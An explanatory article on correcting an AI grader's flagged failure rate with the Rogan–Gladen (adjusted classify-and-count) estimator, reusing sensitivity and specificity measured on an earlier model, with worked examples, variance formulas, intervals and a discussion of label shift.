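# Correcting an AI grader's failure rate with error rates measured on an earlier model

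## What does a grader's failure rate measure, and why reuse its error rates on a new model?

A language model's failure rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable by some stated standard. Developers use failure rates to compare models and decide on releases. Careful human review gives the most trustworthy count, but it is slow and expensive, so developers leave most of the work to a *grader*, which is an automated system, often itself a language model, that labels each output as a failure or not. Research papers mostly call it an "LLM-as-a-judge". Graders pass some failures and flag some acceptable outputs, so the share of outputs they flag generally differs from the share that fail. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for disease. Their standard correction, published by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in 1978, uses the test's known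 error rates to estimate the share of people who are sick from the share who test positive.

To use this remedy, a developer has people label some of the current model's outputs by hand, then compares their labels with the grader's to get the grader's error rates. After the developer updates the model, the grader can run on the new outputs at little cost, but nobody has labelled any of them. The developer would therefore like to correct the new model's failure rate using the error rates measured on the old model.

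OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a typical example of a grader's failure rate. Before the release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the older model GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns "would be graded as violating" its harassment policy. This figure counts the turns the grader would flag, which may differ from the number a careful reader would call violations. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

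### The basic terms

The *true label* of an output is the label that careful human review would give it. The *true failure rate* (π) is the share of a model's outputs whose true label is failure; epidemiologists call this prevalence. The *flagged rate* (p) is the share that the grader labels as failures.

Two numbers describe the grader's mistakes. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that the grader flags a true failure. *Specificity* (Sp) is the probability that it passes an output that is not a failure. *Youden's J* is Se + Sp − 1. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that flags failures and non-failures at the same rate has J = 0, and its verdicts give no information about which outputs are failures.

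To estimate Se and Sp, a developer needs a *calibration set* of outputs that have both a true label and a grader label. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which this set is small because human labels are costly, and a much larger set has only the grader's labels.

As a running example, take a developer whose old model fails on 10% of its outputs, and whose grader has Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.97. Leaving sampling noise aside, 1,000 outputs of the old model divide like this:

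| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| True non-failure | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

Reading across the rows gives a sensitivity of 84 of 100 and a specificity of 873 of 900, so J is 0.81. The flagged rate, from the bottom row, is 11.1%, which is close to the true 10% partly by luck. The grader made 43 mistakes, but the 16 misses offset more than half of the 27 false alarms, leaving a net overcount of 11.

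Real calibration tables have the same layout. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to sort 164 labelled pairs into similar and not similar. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The study used these two rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, about 400 for every labelled one, and listed as a limitation that the correction assumes both rates are constant across the whole set.

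*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human calibration labels contain errors, the measured Se and Sp describe the grader's agreement with the annotator. Its agreement with the truth may be higher or lower. If the human error rates are known, they can be used to correct for this, provided that the grader's and annotator's errors are independent given the true label. That is a strong assumption, since both may make mistakes on the same hard cases. The algebra below assumes that the human labels are correct.

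It also treats a failure as the positive class, so sensitivity is the share of failures that the grader catches. Shen and colleagues do the same, as do Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Noisy but Valid* and the safety benchmark *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which takes "unsafe" as positive. Two of the papers closest to the subject, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), instead count "correct" as positive, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa. For example, Lee and colleagues simulate a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 in their terms. It catches 70% of failures and passes 90% of correct outputs, so here it has Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.9. J is 0.6 either way. Developers' documents often count good outputs too. The GPT-5.6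 card reports a "not_unsafe" score, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate". Subtracting such a score from one gives a flagged rate.

### From true failures to flags

Every flag falls either on a true failure or on an acceptable output. The flagged rate is therefore the sensitivity times the share of outputs that fail, plus the false-positive rate (one minus the specificity) times the share that do not:

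p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

For the old model, this gives 0.84 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.084 + 0.027 = 0.111. The equation is called the *mixing equation* because it mixes two groups of outputs in proportion to their size.

Collecting the terms in π, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, turns it into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·π

The line starts at 1 − Sp, the flagged rate of a model that never fails, and has slope J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the grader has the same error rates on two models, the difference between their flagged rates is J times the difference between their true failure rates. With J = 0.81, a true gap of 10 percentage points becomes a gap of 8.1 points in the flagged rates.

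Whether the grader overcounts or undercounts failures depends on how common they are. Lee and colleagues derive the failure rate at which false alarms and misses cancel, which in the notation used here is π = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), or 15.8% for the grader in the example. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber misses and the flagged rate is too high. The grader would flag 3% of outputs even from a model with no failures. Above it, misses outnumber false alarms, so the grader would flag only 35.4% of outputs from a model that fails on 40%.

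Measuring rare failures requires very high specificity. OpenAI's harassment figure of 8.6 per 100,000 implies that the grader wrongly flagged at most about 8.6 of every 100,000 acceptable turns, a specificity above 99.99%. Even at that specificity, five false alarms per 100,000 would account for more than half of the flags.

A grader with low sensitivity misses many real failures, so its flagged rate can be far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) is a study of a grader that checked AI agents handling transactions in a live product. The grader caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns and flagged nothing in one part of the evaluation. When such a grader's flagged rate is near zero, the true failure rate could be almost any value.

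The mixing equation gives the flagged rate for a known true rate. Feng and colleagues use it to test whether a model's true failure rate is below some tolerance. They convert the tolerance to a flagged rate and compare the model's flagged rate with it, adding a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty about Se and Sp. In the running example, a tolerance of 5% becomes a flagged rate of 7.05%. A developer who wants the failure rate itself has to solve the equation for π, as the Rogan–Gladen estimator does.

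### Why precision and accuracy do not carry over

*Precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are truly failures, may seem a more natural measure to carry from one model to the next than sensitivity and specificity. It also takes less work to measure, because reviewers need to read only what the grader flagged. Some developers do that reading anyway. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the company reviews the content that its automated safety evaluations flag, to check for egregious or dangerous material.

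In the table above, precision is calculated within the column of flagged outputs: 84 of 111 are true failures, or 76%. That column contains both failures and non-failures, so precision depends on how common each is among all outputs. Suppose that the update cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, and that the grader still flags the same share of failures and the same share of non-failures. Among 10,000 outputs of the new model, it flags about 235 of the 280 failures and about 292 of the 9,720 non-failures. Precision is now 235 of 527, or 45%.

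| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 2.8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Flagged rate | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| Precision | 76% | 45% |
| Failures among passed outputs | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 96.6% |

The grader is no worse than it was, but the new model fails less often, so false alarms make up more of what the grader flags. A developer who reused the old column figures would count 76% of the new flags as failures, add 1.8% of the outputs the grader passed, and get a failure rate of 5.7%, about twice the true rate. Subtracting the old overcount from the new flagged rate would also give the wrong answer, because the flagged rate was 1.1 points too high on the old model and is 2.5 points too high on the new one.

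Lee and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a grader's precision changes between models. The probability of a true label given a verdict is proportional to the probability of the verdict given the true label, multiplied by how common that label is. How common the label is changes whenever the model improves or deteriorates, so precision changes too. In a simulation, they fixed the grader's Se and Sp, held the true accuracy of the test outputs at 50%, and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Estimates that relied on the probability of the label given the verdict became biased as soon as the two accuracies differed, but the estimate based on Se and Sp did not.

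*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. It equals Se·π + Sp·(1 − π), an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the failure rate. In the example it rises only from 95.7% to 96.6%, but a grader that never flagged anything would score 90% on the old model and 97.2% on the new one. A change in the failure rate can even reverse which of two graders is more accurate. Collot and colleagues tested two graders on 1,000 labelled outputs, 8.3% of them violations. The first had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, the second 0.57 and 0.92. The second was more accurate, at 0.90 to the first's 0.85. If half the outputs had been violations, the same error rates would have given the first grader an accuracy of 0.81 and the second 0.75.

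### What reuse saves

Sensitivity and specificity can in principle stay fixed while failures become rarer, so they are the candidates for reuse. Fiedler explains that if neither depends on which model wrote the outputs, a developer can estimate both once and apply them to any later model, which requires running the grader but no new human labels. A failure rate obtained this way is a *transported correction*. The alternative, *model-specific calibration*, means labelling outputs of the model under evaluation, which doubles the annotation cost when comparing two models.

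The saving recurs at every model update, and updates come quickly. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart. Labelling also becomes more expensive as models improve, because only true failures can be used to estimate the grader's sensitivity. In the example, reviewers labelling random outputs would have to read about 1,000 from the old model to find 100 true failures, and nearly 3,600 from the new one. Lee and colleagues observe that, because of cost, developers collect calibration labels in advance and keep them fixed, while test outputs keep arriving in batches with different failure rates.

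Reusing error rates on a new model assumes that the grader, including its prompt, has not changed. Both OpenAI cards warn that scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards because policies, graders and datasets evolve. A change of grader is fairly easy to correct for. The developer runs the new grader on the outputs that people have already labelled and recomputes Se and Sp, with no further human work. This does not work when the model changes, because the existing labels are for outputs that the new model did not write.

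The shortcut therefore requires *stable error rates*, meaning that the grader has the same Se and Sp on the new model's outputs as on the old model's. Lee and colleagues assume this because evaluators commonly use the same grader and prompting strategy for both sets of outputs. Collot and colleagues list the same assumption among the limitations of their analysis. Fiedler describes the shortcut, then devotes most of the paper to what goes wrong when the assumption is false.

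## How does the Rogan–Gladen estimator recover the true failure rate?

The Rogan–Gladen estimator comes from solving the mixing equation for π. Take the straight-line form, p = (1 − Sp) + J·π, subtract 1 − Sp from both sides and divide by J:

π̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The hat marks an estimate. In the running example the grader flags 11.1% of the old model's outputs, so π̂ = (0.111 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.081 / 0.81 = 10%, which is the true rate.

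The subtraction removes 3 percentage points, the share of outputs the grader would flag on a model that never failed. This is slightly too much, because only 90% of the outputs are non-failures and they produce 2.7 points of false alarms. The remaining 8.1 points also leave out the failures the grader missed. Dividing by 0.81 corrects for both errors. The same arithmetic converts the updated model's flagged rate of 5.27% to a failure rate of 2.8%, provided that Se and Sp are still 0.84 and 0.97.

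In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen also proposed that a procedure should count as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which means J > 0, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026). Tasche, in *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016), traces the concern behind the formula to at least the 1960s, citing a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck as evidence that researchers already knew that the shares of the classes change from one dataset to another.

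### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The formula is exact when p, Se and Sp are known. In practice a developer estimates p from n graded outputs, Se from m₁ labelled failures and Sp from m₀ labelled non-failures. The *delta method*, a standard approximation, combines the three sampling errors. It starts from how far π̂ moves when each input moves a little, which the derivatives give:

- for the flagged rate, 1/J
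- for sensitivity, −π/J
- for specificity, (1 − π)/J

In the example, overstating the flagged rate by one percentage point raises the corrected rate by 1.23 points. Overstating specificity by one point raises it by 1.11 points, and overstating sensitivity by one point lowers it by 0.12. Specificity has a larger effect than sensitivity because it applies to the 90% of outputs that pass, while sensitivity applies to the 10% that fail.

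Each input is a proportion, so its variance is x(1 − x) divided by the number of outputs behind it. Multiplying each variance by the square of its derivative and adding the results gives

Var(π̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

The addition assumes that the graded outputs and the calibration set are independent samples. Suppose that the developer grades 2,000 outputs and has labels for 100 failures and 300 non-failures:

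| Source of uncertainty | Outputs | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 2,000 graded | 0.87 points | 34.9% |
| Sensitivity | 100 labelled failures | 0.45 points | 9.5% |
| Specificity | 300 labelled non-failures | 1.09 points | 55.6% |
| All three | | 1.47 points | 100% |

The corrected rate is therefore 10%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Running the grader on more outputs could lower the standard error only to 1.18 points, because the grader's error rates would still be estimated from the same calibration labels.

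An approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 7.1% to 12.9%. This interval works badly with few labels or with rates near 0 or 1. For example, if the grader passed all 300 labelled non-failures, the estimated specificity would be 1 and its variance term would be zero, even though 300 labels can't prove that the grader never raises a false alarm.

Lang and Reiczigel proposed a better interval in 2014. It uses the same variance formula but first pulls each proportion slightly towards one half, by adding imaginary observations. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the adjusted values are:

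- p′ = (n·p + z²/2) / (n + z²)
- Se′ = (m₁·Se + 1) / (m₁ + 2)
- Sp′ = (m₀·Sp + 1) / (m₀ + 2)

Putting these into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an adjusted estimate π′. The interval is π′ + d ± z·√V, where V is the variance formula with the adjusted values and sample sizes (n + z², m₁ + 2 and m₀ + 2), and d is a small shift of the centre:

d = 2z²·[ π′·Se′(1 − Se′)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − π′)·Sp′(1 − Sp′)/(m₀ + 2) ]

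The interval is cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, Se′ is 0.833, Sp′ is 0.967 and π′ is 9.8%. The shift is only 0.03 percentage points, and the interval runs from 6.9% to 12.8%.

The same calibration labels are much less informative about the updated model, even if the grader's error rates are exactly the same on it. Suppose the grader flags 105 of 2,000 new outputs. The corrected failure rate is 2.8%, but the Lang–Reiczigel interval runs from 0% to 5.2%, so the developer cannot rule out a failure rate of 0% or 5%. Most of the variance again comes from estimating specificity. Labelling 3,000 non-failures instead of 300 would cut the standard error from 1.34 percentage points to about 0.73, and non-failures are easy to find because they make up most of the outputs.

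### Simulations of the interval

Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, compared the available intervals on about a million simulated surveys. Sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 100%, the disease rate from 0% to 100%, and the validation samples from 50 to 5,000 people. Three of the older methods treat the estimated Se and Sp as exact. Their intervals, and the one Rogan and Gladen suggested, contained the true rate much less often than the intended 95%. The Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals both had coverage close to 95%, usually slightly above it, and the Bayesian intervals were slightly shorter.

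Lee and colleagues applied the Lang–Reiczigel interval to language-model graders. They simulated the grader described earlier (Se = 0.7, Sp = 0.9) at 21 true failure rates from 0% to 100%, with 10,000 runs at each rate. Each run had 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, split equally between the classes. The interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate. An interval around the raw flagged rate almost never did, except at the few rates where false alarms and misses nearly cancel.

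They also tried it on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They estimated each model's win rate, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a random 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. For six models, coverage was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points on average. Each model's calibration votes came from its own comparisons, so the test also leaves open how well the interval works with error rates borrowed from another model.

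### How to divide the labels

Since specificity and sensitivity contribute so unequally, it matters how many labels go to each class. For a grader with Se and Sp close to 1, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest at roughly this ratio, translated into the present notation:

labelled non-failures / labelled failures ≈ [(1 − p)/p] · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

The first factor shifts labels toward the class that is more common among the new outputs, and the second toward the class on which the grader makes more mistakes. In the example they are 8.0 and 0.43, which gives about 3.5 non-failures for every failure, or 310 and 90 out of 400 labels. The split of 300 and 100 used above is close to this. An equal split would raise the standard error from 1.47 to 1.63 points. The updated model's lower flagged rate raises the ratio to almost 8 to 1.

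The rule needs rough values of Se and Sp before the main labelling starts, so Lee and colleagues first label a pilot sample, for example ten outputs of each class. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows an output's true class before reading it. Reviewers would find failures faster among the flagged outputs, but a calibration set gathered that way would overstate sensitivity because it would leave out the failures that the grader passed.

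If the aim were only to measure the old model, it might be better to use the labels without the grader. Counting the failures among 400 random outputs of the old model would give its failure rate with a standard error of 1.5 points, about the same as the correction achieves with 400 labels and 2,000 graded outputs. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if Se and Sp are equal, correction has the lower variance only when both exceed about 0.85 and the failure rate is in a band around 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker ones. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

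Other methods also make better use of labels from the model under evaluation. One is *prediction-powered inference*, which subtracts the grader's average overcount on the labelled outputs from its flagged rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, assuming that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the population being evaluated. The overcount changes with the failure rate, as the example of the updated model showed, so this advantage does not carry over to a new model, where Rogan–Gladen can still be valid.

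### Specificity when failures are rare

A 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, became a well-known example of how imperfect specificity can cause problems through false positives. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey's revised estimate, adjusted for test errors, was that 1.2% of people had antibodies, or 2.8% after weighting for demographics. One reanalysis gave a range of 0% to 2.1%, so every positive result could have been false. The reanalysis combined all the available test data to estimate a specificity of 99.5% (95% range 98.8% to 99.8%) and a sensitivity of 81.8% (range 64.2% to 91.0%).

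The range for sensitivity is 27 points wide and the range for specificity only one point, but the narrow one does far more damage. Take a survey in which 1.5% of people test positive, and apply these figures:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 81.8% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| 64.2% | 99.5% | 1.6% |
| 91.0% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| 81.8% | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| 81.8% | 98.8% | 0.4% |

Varying the specificity across its range changes the corrected failure rate by a factor of four, while varying the sensitivity across its range changes it by less than half. Specificity has the larger effect because, at 98.8%, false positives alone account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points.

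An antibody survey in Ontario had the same problem. *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* gives a main estimate of 0.5% for April 2020, assuming the test had perfect specificity. With a specificity of 99.6% and a slightly higher sensitivity, the estimate fell to 0.08%. The estimate for June, when more people had antibodies, fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.1% to 0.6%.

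Estimating a very high specificity precisely takes many labels. To estimate a specificity of 99.5% with a standard error of 0.1 points, reviewers would need to label about 5,000 non-failures. With far fewer, the corrected rate can be very imprecise. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid tests were positive. The validation study they used included only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of its variance came from estimating specificity on those 32 women.

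### Weak graders and impossible estimates

Everything in the variance formula is divided by J², so a weak grader gives very uncertain corrections. With J = 0.81 the correction multiplies the sampling error of the flagged rate by 1.23, and with J = 0.3 it multiplies it by 3.3. At J = 0 the denominator is zero and no estimate exists. (If J is clearly negative, the formula works again, as Edwards and colleagues point out, because a grader that is reliably wrong is still informative.)

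In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five*, the grader flagged none of 100 conversations with a food-ordering agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With p = 0, the numerator of the formula is Sp − 1, which is at most zero, so the corrected rate cannot be above zero for any grader with J > 0. The grader flagged nothing partly because of its software. The underlying language model often noted defects in its comments, but the final verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks. The study also calculates that a flagged rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, given a sensitivity of about 0.2 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1. It had not measured the specificity and presents the range only as an illustration.

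The corrected rate can also fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1. It stays within that range only if the flagged rate is between 1 − Sp and Se, so in the example any flagged rate below 3% gives a negative estimate. This happened in about 4% of the data sets that Flor and colleagues simulated. The true Se and Sp never changed in those simulations, so sampling error was the only cause.

The usual remedy is to *clip* the estimate, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Clipping always moves an impossible estimate closer to the truth, but it biases the average. For example, if a new model never fails, and we have 2,000 graded outputs and the 300 labelled non-failures from before, its corrected rate would be negative about half the time and the errors would average roughly zero. Clipping removes the negative errors, which raises the average reported rate to about 0.5%.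 A developer who averages clipped rates over many low-failure categories would therefore overstate the overall rate.

Clipping can also hide signs that the reused error rates are wrong. If the grader flags 2% of the new model's outputs, the corrected rate is −1.2%, which is less than one standard error below zero, so chance is a reasonable explanation. If it flags 0.5%, the corrected rate is −3.1%, about 2.4 standard errors below zero, which suggests that the reused specificity is wrong for the new model. After clipping, both would appear as 0%. Flor and colleagues advise that an impossible estimate may be a reason not to correct until someone has checked the error rates. They repeat Greiner and Gardner's warning that correcting with error rates that do not fit the population can be very misleading. The unclipped figure is therefore worth reporting alongside the clipped one.

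### When correction makes the figure worse

Even with the right Se and Sp, the estimator has a small bias in finite samples, because it divides by an estimate of J. Lee and colleagues approximate this bias as

[ π·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − π)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

In the running example, this bias is less than 0.01 percentage points and can be ignored. It matters for weak graders with few labels. If Se and Sp were both 0.65, with 30 labels in each class, the formula would give an average estimate almost 7 points below a true rate of 10%.

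The extra variance is usually a bigger problem than this bias, and it can outweigh the benefit of correcting. The *mean squared error*, a common measure of overall error, is the squared bias plus the variance. On the old model, the raw flagged rate is 1.1 points too high and has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the square root of its mean squared error is 1.3 points. For the corrected rate, it is 1.5 points, so the developer would on average have been closer to the truth without the correction.

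The raw rate is more accurate on the old model because that model's failure rate is near 15.8%, the rate at which the grader's mistakes cancel. On the updated model, the raw rate is 2.5 points too high, so its typical error is 2.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the corrected rate. With three times as many labels in each class, the corrected rate would be more accurate on the old model too, with a typical error of 1.1 points.

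### An applied example

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of AI-written paper reviews, shows how much a correction can depend on a few labels. GPT-5.4 judged whether two criticisms of the same paper were similar, meaning that they made the same point. With the error rates given earlier (61/70 and 91/94), the corrected rate is (p − 0.032)/0.840, which the study sets to zero if p is below 3.2%.

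| Who wrote the two criticisms | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |
| A human and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |

The correction barely changes the highest rate but removes almost half of the lowest. As a result, AI reviewers appear to repeat each other about six times as often as humans do, compared with 3.5 times before the correction. This increase depends largely on three false positives among the 94 dissimilar pairs. The corrected rate for human pairs would have been about 4.6% with two false positives and about 0.8% with five.

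Criticisms of the same paper are not independent, so the variance formula above would have understated the uncertainty. The study instead calculated its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values of Se and Sp from their sampling distributions, and applied the correction again.

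Bootstrapping cannot correct for calibration labels that come from the wrong kind of pair, though. All 164 calibration pairs included at least one AI-written criticism, so the study did not directly measure GPT-5.4's error rates on pairs written by two humans. It assumed that the rates were the same for those pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

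## What is adjusted classify-and-count, and when does label shift justify it?

Computer scientists reached the same correction starting from *classifiers*, which are programs that sort items into classes. They often cared less about which items belonged to a class than about how common the class was. Forman (2008), in *Quantifying counts and costs via classification*, calls estimating how common a class is *quantification* and gives the example of tracking influenza cases from month to month. A grader is a classifier with two classes, so estimating a failure rate is a quantification problem.

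The obvious method is *classify and count*, which runs the classifier on every item and reports the share it puts in the class. For a grader, that share is the flagged rate. If false alarms and misses cancel out at one failure rate, they stop cancelling out when failures become more or less common. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that if the true share never changed, nobody would need a classifier to estimate it, because the share in the labelled data would already be the answer. Quantification, the task of estimating that share, is therefore useful mainly when the share changes, which is also when classify and count goes wrong.

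Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, separated this problem from that of labelling each case correctly. His *adjusted classify-and-count*, or adjusted count, uses the classifier's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR):

π̂ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The true-positive rate is the sensitivity, Se, and the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. Substituting these into the adjusted classify-and-count formula gives (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1), which is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so the variance formula and intervals given earlier also apply.

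Most quantification studies use one set of labelled items both to train the classifier and to measure its error rates. Researchers have to hold some of those items back from training, because a classifier does better on items it has already seen. A developer who uses a ready-made grader avoids this problem, unless they adjusted its prompt until it did well on the calibration set. In that case, the measured Se and Sp would be too high even for the old model.

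### Label shift and stable error rates

The usual justification for adjusted count is *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the items within each class look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a program that reads chest X-rays. For several months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but in January the rate rises to 5%. This is label shift if an outbreak has made pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray.

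To state the condition formally, let x be an output together with the prompt it answers, and let y be its true label. Label shift means that

P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y) for every x and both values of y

Under label shift, the new model's failures look like a random sample of the old model's failures, and the same is true of its non-failures. Only the proportion of failures differs between the models.

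Lipton and colleagues prove that label shift keeps a classifier's error rates constant. The proof is short. Sensitivity is the grader's average chance of flagging an output, taken over all the failures:

Se = Σ P(flag | x) · P(x | failure)

The first factor depends only on the grader, which has not changed. The second is the same for both models by assumption, so the sum is too. The same argument works for specificity.

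The grader's error rates can also stay the same without label shift. Suppose half of the old model's failures are invented citations and half are arithmetic mistakes, while all of the new model's failures are invented citations. This isn't label shift, because the failures now look different. But if the grader catches 84% of each kind, its sensitivity is still 0.84. The adjusted count is still correct if specificity is also unchanged, because the two-class formula requires only that Se and Sp stay the same.

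Label shift is a useful assumption because, when it holds, every possible grader's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, so a developer doesn't have to establish this separately for each grader. However, an update can easily change what a model's failures look like as well as how many there are, and label shift allows only the number to change.

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) proves that adjusted count is *Fisher consistent* under label shift, meaning that it would give the true failure rate if applied to the whole population instead of a sample. This holds even if the grader is inaccurate, as long as it flags failures and non-failures at different rates. The proof uses label shift only to replace the new error rates with the old ones, so it also holds without label shift if the error rates stay the same.

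He illustrates the result with a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.84, calibrated on data in which half of the items are positive:

| True rate in the new data | Plain count | Adjusted count, whole population | Adjusted count, one sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.6% | 1.0% | −0.1% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 22.7% | 10.0% | 9.5% |

Fisher consistency does not remove sampling error. In the last column, the estimate for the rarest class is slightly negative, even with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled items.

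### Five estimators on the same update

Lee and colleagues list five ways to estimate a rate from a grader's verdicts and a calibration set, together with what each assumes. The running example shows how much the choice matters. The old model fails on 10% of its outputs and the new one on 2.8%, Se and Sp remain 0.84 and 0.97, and the grader flags 5.27% of the new outputs. With no sampling noise, the five estimators give these results:

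| Estimator | What it assumes | Estimate for the new model | Share of the real fall it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | False alarms and misses cancel on the new model | 5.3% | 81% |
| Old model's failure rate | The failure rate has not changed | 10.0% | 0% |
| Difference estimator | The grader's net overcount has not changed | 4.2% | 81% |
| Conditional calibration | The share of failures among flagged outputs, and among passed outputs, has not changed | 5.7% | 60% |
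| Adjusted count | Se and Sp have not changed | 2.8% | 100% |

The difference estimator, which prediction-powered inference uses, subtracts the old overcount of 1.1 percentage points, but the overcount on the new model is about 2.5 points. When Se and Sp are stable, this estimator is off by (2 − Se − Sp) times the change in the failure rate. Here, that error is 0.19 × 7.2 = 1.4 points.

Conditional calibration reuses the grader's precision on the old model, so it gives the same 5.7% as before. In this example, that is less accurate than the raw flagged rate, even though the method uses the human labels. Its estimate always falls between the new model's true failure rate and the old model's, so it understates both improvements and deteriorations.

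Only the adjusted count reflects the whole improvement, but it is noisy. With the 100 labelled failures and 300 labelled non-failures used earlier, its standard error on the new model was 1.34 points, about as large as the difference estimator's bias. A developer with so few labels might therefore get a figure further from the truth than 4.2% is. More labels from the old model would reduce this noise but not the other estimators' bias.

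### More than two classes

Some graders sort outputs into several classes, such as acceptable, minor failure and severe failure. Two error rates are then not enough, and a *confusion matrix* takes their place. Each column gives the probabilities of the grader's possible verdicts for one true class. For example:

| Grader's verdict | Truly acceptable | Truly minor | Truly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
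| Acceptable | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Minor | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Severe | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Suppose that 95% of a new model's outputs are acceptable, 4% are minor failures and 1% are severe. The grader will call 0.01 × 95% + 0.10 × 4% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.15% of them severe, more than twice the true share. It will call 4.85% minor and 93% acceptable. Each of these figures is a mixture of the three true shares, which gives three equations with three unknowns. In matrix form, with C for the confusion matrix, q for the list of verdict shares and μ for the list of true shares,

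q = C·μ, so μ = C⁻¹·q

Solving the equations gives 95%, 4% and 1%. With two classes, the matrix calculation reduces to the adjusted count, and the determinant of the matrix is Youden's J. A matrix with determinant zero has no inverse, just as the two-class formula is undefined when J = 0.

Lipton and colleagues developed this approach independently of the earlier epidemiological work. They called it *black box shift estimation* because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Besides label shift and an invertible matrix, they require every class in the new data to appear in the old data. If an updated model fails in a way that the old one never did, the calibration set contains no examples from which to estimate that failure's column of the matrix.

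They also prove a limit on the error. Let w be the list of ratios between each class's new share and its old share. With k classes, m labelled items and n unlabelled ones, the squared error in estimating w is, with high probability, at most

(constant / σ²) · [ ‖w‖²·log(m)/m + k·log(n)/n ]

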